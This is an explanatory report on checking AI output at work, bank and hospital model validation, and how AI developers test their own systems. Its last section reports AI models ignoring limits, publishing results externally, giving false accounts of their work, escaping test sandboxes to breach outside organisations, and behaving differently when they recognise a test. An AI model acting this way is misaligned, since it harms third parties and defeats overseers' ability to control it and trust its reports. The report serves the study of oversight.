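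When reviewers can't keep up, their manager can ask them to check everything faster or to check fewer things properly. On Lijo's curve, if finding an error takes four minutes on average, a four-minute check finds 63% of errors and a two-minute check finds 39%. Two-minute checks on every claim would therefore catch more errors than four-minute checks on half the claims, which would catch 32% of all errors. But if reviewers spend the first minute of each check opening the order record and the photographs, a four-minute check finds 53% and a two-minute check finds 22%. Four-minute checks on half the claims would then catch more, at 26% of all errors. Most real checks need some preparation, so when the queue is long, it is usually better to choose which claims to check properly than to rush through all of them.

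### Misjudging the time AI saves

Managers need to know how much time AI saves before they can plan enough time for review, and people are poor judges of that. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

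That trial used tools from early 2025, and the slowdown probably no longer holds. METR (2026), which ran it, began a larger trial with 57 developers in August 2025. The ten who had taken part before were about 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits were about 4% faster. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. The true gain is therefore likely to be larger.

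The slowdown has ended, but there is still reason to doubt people's own estimates. In a later survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported that AI made them three times as fast, at the median, but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. An executive who sets targets from the threefold figure will probably leave too little time for review.

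### Targets that leave out checking

Some employers now require their staff to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, an e-commerce company that calls effective AI use "a fundamental expectation", and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. An employee who must show more output has to find time for it, and few managers would notice if she did so by checking less, though neither policy tells anyone to skip a check.

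A target can weaken review even when nobody cheats. He et al. looked for signs that developers had gamed the target, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Instead, the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The developers appear to have met the target honestly, but review still became thinner because the target didn't include it.

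A target can even penalise a clerk for finding an error. In the model from *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker who detects a mistake must redo the task herself. At the retailer, the check takes four minutes and deciding the claim takes about six more. If her target counts only finished claims, finding the error puts her about ten minutes behind a colleague who approved the claim unread.

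The burden of checking also falls unevenly. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, where models trained mainly on Western text often lack local knowledge. Among people who had met unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. A company that sets the same speed target everywhere is therefore harder on staff whose work the AI knows least about, because they have the most reason to check.

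### Hidden use and silence

Employees still risk disapproval if they admit to using AI, despite employers' enthusiasm for it. In the 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, more than half of employees said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own. They may be right to worry about what colleagues will think. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. Participants expected colleagues to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and people did judge AI users more harshly. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

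Work is harder to check when people hide their use of AI. A reviewer who thinks a colleague wrote a report will look for the mistakes that colleague usually makes, and may not think to confirm that the references exist. If she does find an invented reference, the organisation will blame the colleague's carelessness and learn nothing about the AI. Someone who hides her use of AI also has to hide how she checked its output, so nobody else can learn from a good method.

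People also keep quiet when they have doubts about something their managers favour. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, most of whom had at some point kept a concern from their boss. They commonly feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship they valued. The study is small and predates modern AI, but employees seem likely to keep quiet about their doubts when the chief executive has publicly praised an AI. In a company that has dismissed people for not using AI, an employee may worry that reporting the AI's errors will look like resistance.

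### When a check looks like an accusation

Most AI output at work reaches a reviewer through a colleague who has already approved it, so asking to see the evidence can sound like calling the colleague lazy.

*The Hidden Costs of Control*, a 2006 paper by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, reports the classic experiment showing that control can backfire. One player received 120 points and decided how many to give to a second player, who got two points for each one given. The second player could first impose a small minimum or leave the choice free. Most people gave less when the second player imposed the minimum. Those who reacted badly mostly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

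The result applies only loosely to checking, because the minimum restricted what people could do, whereas an audit only reviews their work afterwards. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with 476 people and again found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. This research isn't a reason for a retailer to give up audits, but it is a reason to choose cases at random and include managers' work, so that the audits don't single anyone out for suspicion.

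### How unchecked use spreads

People copy what they see colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explores where that could lead, using a computer simulation that contains no data from any workplace.

In the simulation, 400 workers each face 100 tasks in turn. They can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. They choose based on how good they think the AI is, how hard the task is and how much effort checking takes, and then update their opinion of the AI. Checking shows them how good the answer was. Accepting it unchecked gives them weaker evidence and a more favourable impression of the AI, because some errors stay hidden.

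Biswas first let the workers learn from each other's results. Their opinions of the AI converged, but on average they relied on it no more than before. That changed when they could also see how many colleagues had accepted answers unchecked, because each such colleague made doing the same more attractive. In a setting with a poor AI and hard tasks, checking fell from 29% of decisions to 0.2% as this influence grew stronger, although neither the AI nor the workers' abilities had changed. The decline was gradual, so it would be easy to miss in a real office.

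Biswas then tested three ways to reverse this, starting from a version where only 4% of decisions were checks. Making checks easier raised that share to 12%, and making unchecked use less attractive raised it to 17%. Making colleagues' checks visible, so that each one made checking more attractive, raised it to 100%, although weaker versions of this remedy only partly restored checking.

The ranking of the remedies is less secure than it looks. Biswas made the pull of visible checking, the top-ranked remedy, more than three times as strong as the pull of visible unchecked use (1.0 against 0.3). In a separate analysis of the same difficult setting, also in the paper, the cost of checking influenced over-reliance more than any other factor varied. The model also assumes that people copy visible behaviour, so the simulation shows that copying would be enough to make checking collapse, but not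 that copying is why real people stop checking. A company could test this by showing some teams how often their colleagues check and comparing them with teams that don't see it.

### Rejecting a useful AI after one mistake

Organisations can also go wrong by abandoning an AI that works. Biswas cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who called this "algorithm aversion". People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so seen it err, became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person.

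The retailer could easily do the same. If one embarrassing refusal reached a newspaper and the managers returned every claim to the clerks, the retailer would lose the $40,000 a month it saves by using an unchecked AI with a 2% error rate. Customers would suffer too, because the clerks make twice as many mistakes. Yet the managers would learn very little from the story, because they approved the AI knowing it would make about 200 mistakes a month.

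A single error can still justify suspending an AI if it reveals a kind of failure that the tests seemed to rule out, such as obeying an instruction in a customer's message. The old error rate then no longer predicts how often the AI will fail. So managers should first ask whether the tests had already counted errors like this one.

Regular checking can make this kind of rejection more likely, because people who check see more errors. In Biswas's simulation, workers who checked a poor AI rightly ended up trusting it less than those who didn't. To keep staff from losing trust in a good AI, the retailer can report its errors next to the clerks' errors on the same kinds of claim. "The AI got 20 of 1,000 wrong and we got 40" is harder to misread than a list of the AI's worst mistakes.

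In later experiments by Dietvorst and his colleagues, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting clerks overrule the AI may therefore keep them from rejecting it altogether, and may also catch some of its errors.

### Making room for checks

Organisations have to schedule time for checking. The retailer handles about 330 claims a day. Checking a random tenth of them, plus the 17 or so that involve expensive goods, comes to 50 checks, which take three hours and 20 minutes. If the retailer assigns that time to named people and doesn't count it against their targets, staff can't quietly drop the checks on a busy day. More claims also require more hours of checking, so the retailer should find the extra reviewers before it gives the AI more work.

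He and colleagues similarly recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keeping track of what nobody looks at any more. Their advice is reasonable given what they saw, but they haven't tested it. Giving people more time probably isn't enough on its own, because people in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted about as many wrong answers without a time limit as with one.

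Senior managers can make checking normal by letting others see them do it. An executive might open a meeting by saying which figure in an AI-written briefing she looked up, where she looked and what she found. She should include the checks that found nothing, or staff will conclude that checking is worthwhile only when it finds a serious problem. The evidence for this is thin, as it comes mainly from Biswas's simulation, but the practice takes a minute and also makes it safer to admit using AI. It will achieve little if she then praises whoever closed the most claims.

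People who report errors also need protection. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The retailer could promise not to discipline a clerk who reports that she approved a wrong decision. It would still hold her responsible for skipping a required step if an audit found the lapse before she reported it.

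In a blame-free system, more reports may not mean more mistakes. When Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units in the 1990s, the better-led units had more recorded errors, apparently because their nurses felt safer reporting them. If the retailer's reports triple in the month after it makes its promise, the AI may be no worse than before. Its managers should read the reports to learn what kinds of mistakes the AI makes and use the random audits to measure how often it makes them.

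## How banks and hospitals check their models

Most of the methods described so far are optional. Large American banks have worked under official guidance on checking their models since 2011. American hospitals had much less guidance on how to test their models when they started using them to predict which patients would fall seriously ill. Comparing the two gives some idea of whether rules make organisations scrutinise their models or only produce more documents.

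### What regulators ask of banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to spot fraud and to estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risks of these models, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, replaced it in April 2026.

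SR 26-2 describes an inventory of every model a bank uses or is developing, because a bank can't check models it doesn't know about. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, which means finding out whether it performs as expected and where its limits are. Validators examine the model's assumptions, data and test results. They also compare its predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default and 3% do, the validators have to work out whether the design is faulty or a recession has changed the borrowers' circumstances. Monitoring continues after launch because customers, products and markets change.

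Under the guidance, the extent of this work depends on a model's purpose and how much business relies on it. The guidance also covers models that a bank buys. Even if a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank can compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes.

The most distinctive idea in the guidance is effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to be objective about them and the standing to get the model changed. Two of the three aren't enough. A developer's closest colleague may lack independence, and an outside consultant may have no way to stop a launch.

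SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI (such as large language models) and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers ordinary statistical models and other kinds of AI.

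Supervisors had already begun to relax their approach. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) describes how the OCC stopped giving banks with less than $30 billion in assets negative feedback solely for how often or how widely they validate models. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk in April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

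There is a reasonable case for the looser approach. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* describes past bank examinations as more of a "check-the-box" exercise. Validators who spend their time documenting harmless models for an examiner have less time for dangerous ones. SR 26-2 attributes the quality of a review to its rigour, not to the reviewers' place on the organisation chart. But a validator who wants to block a profitable model may need the threat of an examiner's criticism to win the argument, and the new guidance weakens that threat.

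### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan Chase approved a new risk model about nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, and the model failed badly. It estimated value-at-risk, which at JPMorgan meant the loss that a set of investments should exceed on only one trading day in 20. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up a large and complicated position in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January 2012 the office's estimated value-at-risk rose enough to help push the whole bank over its limit.

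The office was developing a new model, and the bank adopted it at the end of that month. The estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the position hadn't become any safer. It roughly tripled in size during the quarter.

JPMorgan's own inquiry, published in January 2013, found that the bank's model reviewers had noticed staff running the calculation by hand through a series of spreadsheets and had called the process "error prone". They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process, and nobody followed up. The reviewers had also asked for only limited comparison of the model's estimates with past results. The office had pressed them to hurry. The inquiry found some evidence that they did, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

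One of the spreadsheets was supposed to measure how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead, which is twice the average, so every movement looked half as large as it was.

Outcomes analysis could probably have exposed an error of this size. A correct estimate should be too low on about three of the 60 or so trading days in a quarter. If daily results follow a bell curve, an estimate half the correct size would be too low on about 12. A fair test could also have been run on the previous year's results before anyone relied on the new model.

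The bank went back to the old model in May 2012, and its losses on the position reached about $6.2 billion. The new model was only part of the cause. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of the year. Managers who disregarded so many warnings might have disregarded a correct value-at-risk figure too.

The reviewers had at least some of the expertise that effective challenge requires, since they identified the spreadsheets as a danger, but they don't seem to have had the standing to make the office fix them first. SR 26-2 would still let a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is complete, but it recommends controls in the meantime, such as limits on the model's use. JPMorgan could have kept running the old model alongside the new one and used the higher estimate until the automation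 was finished.

The case also shows the danger of defining "model" too narrowly. SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. A value-at-risk model would still count, but a bank's model reviewers might assume that someone else is responsible for checking a spreadsheet that feeds it. According to IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management*, the withdrawn OCC handbook told examiners that risk controls should fit a tool's complexity and extent, whether or not the tool met the definition of a model.

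### Whether validation has prevented losses

Evidence that validation has prevented losses is hard to find. When validators reject a model, any loss it would have caused never happens, and banks rarely publish what their validators rejected. Bank examiners' findings are also mostly confidential. Famous failures such as JPMorgan's are therefore weak evidence of how well validation works on average.

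Some research suggests validation leaves serious bias in place. The economists Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared American banks' risk estimates for loans they shared, and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. These banks had the most to gain from low estimates, which reduce the capital a bank must hold. Regulators require banks to validate these models, so validation evidently didn't remove the bias, though it may have reduced it.

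The lack of evidence is a weak argument for dropping validation, because the losses validation guards against are rare and huge. If thorough validation cost a bank $50 million a year, it would pay for itself by preventing one loss the size of JPMorgan's every 124 years. No bank's record is long enough to show whether it does. Banks could publish more useful evidence each year, such as how many models their validators changed, delayed or stopped, and whether developers met the conditions attached to each approval. Reporting on those conditions would have revealed that JPMorgan had not finished its automation.

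### The OCC's framework for generative AI

SR 26-2 told banks to use their existing risk management to decide how to control generative AI and agents. A commentary in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that this left bankers to sort out many concerns themselves. On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies now use.

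The OCC framework has sixteen components, which are mostly familiar areas of control such as testing, privacy, vendor risk and internal audit. It groups them under six pillars:

- Purpose: what the system may do.
- Risk: what happens if its output or action is wrong.
- Control: what prevents harmful or unauthorised actions.
- Oversight: who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience: how the bank contains a failure and recovers from it.
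- Assurance: what evidence shows that the controls keep working.

Examiners can also place each use of AI in one of four illustrative tiers. The table is based on the fuller one in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy; large impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Making payments, deciding on credit in real time, releasing transactions held for suspected fraud |
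| 2: High | Acts directly while a person monitors it, or carries great weight in a decision | Helping to assess borrowers, writing to customers on its own initiative, clearing money-laundering alerts |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summarising documents for a credit memo |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | Answering employees' general questions |

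Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for assigning systems to tiers: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how explainable its outputs are and where the system came from. Technical sophistication isn't one of them, and by the OCC's reasoning a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The retailer's ladder of authority follows the same principle.

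One weakness of the tiers is that adding a person who must approve each output can move a system into a lower tier, with lighter controls, even if that person approves nearly everything, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The framework partly anticipates this. According to Crowell & Moring, it is meant to keep human roles from being reduced to "a nominal click", and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action. Reviewers can have all of these and still miss errors, so a bank that wanted a lower tier because of its reviewers could plant errors and show the examiner how many they caught.

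Steptoe notes that, under the framework, a single validation may not be enough when a system's outputs vary from run to run or a vendor can update the model. The framework may also treat an action outside the AI's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. Otherwise, a lucky result could hide that the AI had exceeded its authority.

None of this creates a new requirement, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Examiners can raise concerns, but under rules that took effect on 2 November 2026 they can issue a formal "matter requiring attention" only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. If a bank's staff approve an agent's letters to customers without reading them, examiners might therefore object but make no formal finding until a letter breaks consumer law.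 Existing laws on lending, payments and consumer protection still apply in full, and may well do more than the framework to make banks careful.

Examiners also need the time and skill to ask good questions. Mondaq reports that staff cuts have reduced the number of experienced examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published their own AI examination questions and risk tiers in September 2026. Both sets of guidance are too new to have a track record.

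### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without any published independent evaluation. *Bending the patient safety curve* attributes the model's success to convenience rather than rigorous outside testing, since Epic had built it into software the hospitals already had.

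In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing and much lower than Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, but only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. The model had the best chance of helping when it flagged sepsis patients whom doctors hadn't treated promptly, and this happened in just 7% of the sepsis cases.

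Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders can seem accurate when it is only reflecting the doctor's suspicion.

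*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on any one of these studies could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well the model would work for its own patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four large health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it outperformed the first version at every site. The new version also addressed several faults that outside researchers had identified. This is some of the best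 evidence from either sector that independent checking leads to a better model, though Epic might have made the changes anyway.

The new version still needs local testing. To find 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases. Even at settings that found 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients didn't have sepsis. The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model could warn doctors about only 42% of the total (60% of the remaining 70%).

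The study has limits that would apply to most hospitals' own tests. The researchers identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt those orders, which would make the alert look right. They found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. They also didn't measure whether the model saved lives.

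In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told the researchers that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version, while 95 used the new one. Some of those that kept the old version may have tested it and found that it worked well enough for their patients. But a published failure doesn't make every user switch a model off, and no rule obliged these hospitals to explain why they kept it.

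### How many hospitals test their models

In 2023, about 65% of American hospitals surveyed used predictive models built into their patient records, and 61% of those hospitals had tested models for accuracy on their own data, according to a study by Nong and colleagues that MedTech Dive reported in January 2025. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that the share of adopting hospitals that tested the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that tested for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated models after launch.

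These are hospitals' own reports, and they don't show how good the tests were. A hospital would give the same answer whether a doctor had confirmed the diagnoses in hundreds of patient records or staff had accepted the vendor's definition of sepsis and run the vendor's report. Published results are much rarer than the surveys imply. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* cites a review that found reports of accuracy after launch for only one of 14 AI systems that hospitals were using to predict which patients would get worse.

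The survey's questions about testing also covered only predictive AI, as *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. These notes are harder to test than a sepsis score, because someone has to compare each one with the recording to find what the AI left out. In hospitals, as in banks, the formal measures of checking cover older models better than the ones spreading fastest.

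In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. It asks hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, monitor its performance, assess its risks and biases, and report safety incidents confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them. The guidance is voluntary. Making it a condition of accreditation would give it much more force, because hospitals depend on accreditation, but inspectors might then accept a policy and a signed form as enough. They could avoid this by asking to see the latest local test results and what the hospital did about them.

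### What made the checks work

JPMorgan's check failed even though the bank had official guidance, a review team and a formal approval process. The Michigan researchers had no comparable rule to follow, but their check exposed the failings of a model that hundreds of hospitals trusted. One difference was that the Michigan team chose its own definition of sepsis and tested the model against it, while JPMorgan's reviewers depended heavily on work by the office that wanted approval. Academics also have more to gain from finding that a popular model fails, because they can publish a paper about it, whereas a bank's reviewer has to argue with a powerful colleague.

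The Michigan team could publish its findings but lacked the other half of effective challenge, the power to make other hospitals act on them. JPMorgan's reviewers could in principle have refused approval, but they gave way. A rule seems most useful where it strengthens that power, for example by requiring a senior manager to explain in writing why the organisation is keeping a model that failed its test. Requiring a validation report achieves less if nobody has to act on a bad one.

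Whether a hospital checks its models also depends on its money and expertise. *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance* reports that larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to test models for accuracy and bias on their own data. Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure accuracy precisely. One with 3,000 visits a year and the 3.3% sepsis rate of the 2026 study would see about 100 sepsis cases a year. If the model found 60 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 50% to 70%, and the hospital would need someone who could calculate that range.

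Small banks are in a similar position. SR 26-2 mostly leaves them out because their operations tend to be simpler. That reason is fair for a spreadsheet that forecasts branch costs, but less convincing for a credit model bought from the same vendor that supplies the largest banks, because the small bank takes on the same possible flaws and has fewer people who can find them.

Organisations that use the same model could share the work of checking it. The four health systems in the 2026 study agreed on one definition of sepsis and one method, analysed their own patients and combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group of small hospitals or banks could hire one team of validators to work in the same way, and that team would not work for the vendor or for any one user's managers. Each member would still have to set its own alert level and check its own recent cases, because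 the setting that was right for Emory was wrong for Michigan.

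## How AI developers test and trust their own systems

The companies that build AI also rely on it for their own work. They can test it in ways that a bank or a hospital usually can't, because they can read a model's reasoning, run the same test on every version and retrain a model that fails. But they also have reasons to be lenient, since they sell the models they test and a more capable model helps them build the next one.

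### How far Anthropic relies on Claude

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality.

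These figures come from Anthropic itself, which often uses Claude to judge the quality of Claude's work. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counted a session as a success if Claude had clearly done the task without needing correction. If the programmer and the judge both missed a mistake, the session would still count as a success.

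Claude also reviews every proposed change to the code. Anthropic estimated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which makes it useful alongside human review but a poor replacement for it. Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code. The share could be lower for code Claude wrote, because a model and the model checking it tend to make the same mistakes.

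Anthropic tested its models' research judgment using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It chose the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026.

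The researchers had chosen badly in all 129 cases, so their choices were easy to improve on. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time. A model's success rate in ordinary research would therefore depend on how often researchers choose well. If they do so nine times in ten, a model with the success rates from these two tests would suggest the better step about 24% of the time.

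In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of it, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and does none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic built the index itself from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

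Even an accurate index would measure how much authority Claude has, not whether it has earned that authority. The share could rise because Claude has improved or because busy staff give it vaguer instructions.

### Tests that changed a decision

OpenAI has twice held back a model this year because of how it behaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first case, which involved a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring and found that it sometimes ignored limits on what it could do. It once published results outside the company despite an instruction to share them only internally. Existing tests had missed this behaviour. Earlier models had usually given up when they met an obstacle, but this one kept trying.

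OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. This matters because steps that look harmless individually can together lead to something nobody would approve. A retailer that gives an AI agent longer tasks would face the same problem at the "act after approval" level, where a clerk could approve ten steps that each seem reasonable but lead to a refund that shouldn't be made.

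Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, OpenAI gives no counts, and it developed the safeguards from the same kind of failures that it replayed. A fair test required new situations, just as the Toronto hospital needed new patients to test its repaired kidney model. Renewed internal use provided some, and OpenAI reported no serious breach of the safeguards in the first several weeks.

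The case supports extending authority in steps, because limited use exposed what the tests had missed. But limited use still had effects outside the company. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the model had published, other people had already built on them. No harm seems to have followed, but a leaked customer file would have been just as hard to take back.

The second case was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which Saachi Jain,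 OpenAI's head of safety systems, did not publicly identify.

OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model over safety standards, so its test was one that a model could fail. It confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most welcome. Outsiders still can't tell how strict the test was, because OpenAI hasn't published the scores or the standard. Holding one model back was also easier because OpenAI had others to offer. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the company had added two other models to its range the week before and had more on the way.

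Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, which suggests a lower bar for internal use. Yet the long-running model did its damage before any release, and a developer's staff usually get its strongest models first. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models that autumn. A criterion that applies only at launch does not cover what a model does in the months before.

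### Tests that nobody had made safe

Other incidents happened during the tests themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with about 1,200 agents that it believed were isolated. According to METR's investigation in August, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

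OpenAI contained the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run had reached an outside chatbot, the company temporarily stopped training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. The Free Press Journal also reports that another OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system database.

Anthropic had similar failures. In late July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Staff had trusted a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself, but at least three months after the earliest of these evaluations, which dated back to April. It then halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training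 environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

Both companies were testing the models but assuming that the environment was safe. After years without an escape, they probably came to treat that assumption as fact. But if earlier models stopped at the first obstacle, as OpenAI says its own did, the record mainly shows that no model had made a persistent attempt to escape. The rule of three fails here because the new models differ from those that produced the record.

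A developer could give the test environment its own acceptance criterion. People who didn't build the environment would check it against that criterion before each dangerous test. They would also set off a harmless alarm to see who notices and how quickly, since outsiders noticed first in the Hugging Face case.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the results may be uninformative even in a safe environment. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR considered the risk low but worried that the model's awareness of being evaluated could weaken the evidence.

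The effect on the statistics is easy to calculate in the worst case. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises, and it recognises a share *r* of them. Then only (1 − *r*)*n* of *n* tests reveal anything about its ordinary behaviour, and after a faultless run the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is about

3/((1 − *r*)*n*)

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure and recognises none of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If it recognises 90% of them, the bound rises to 1%, and if it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound. Developers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, but it may do so without writing it down, so they cannot know exactly what share it recognised.

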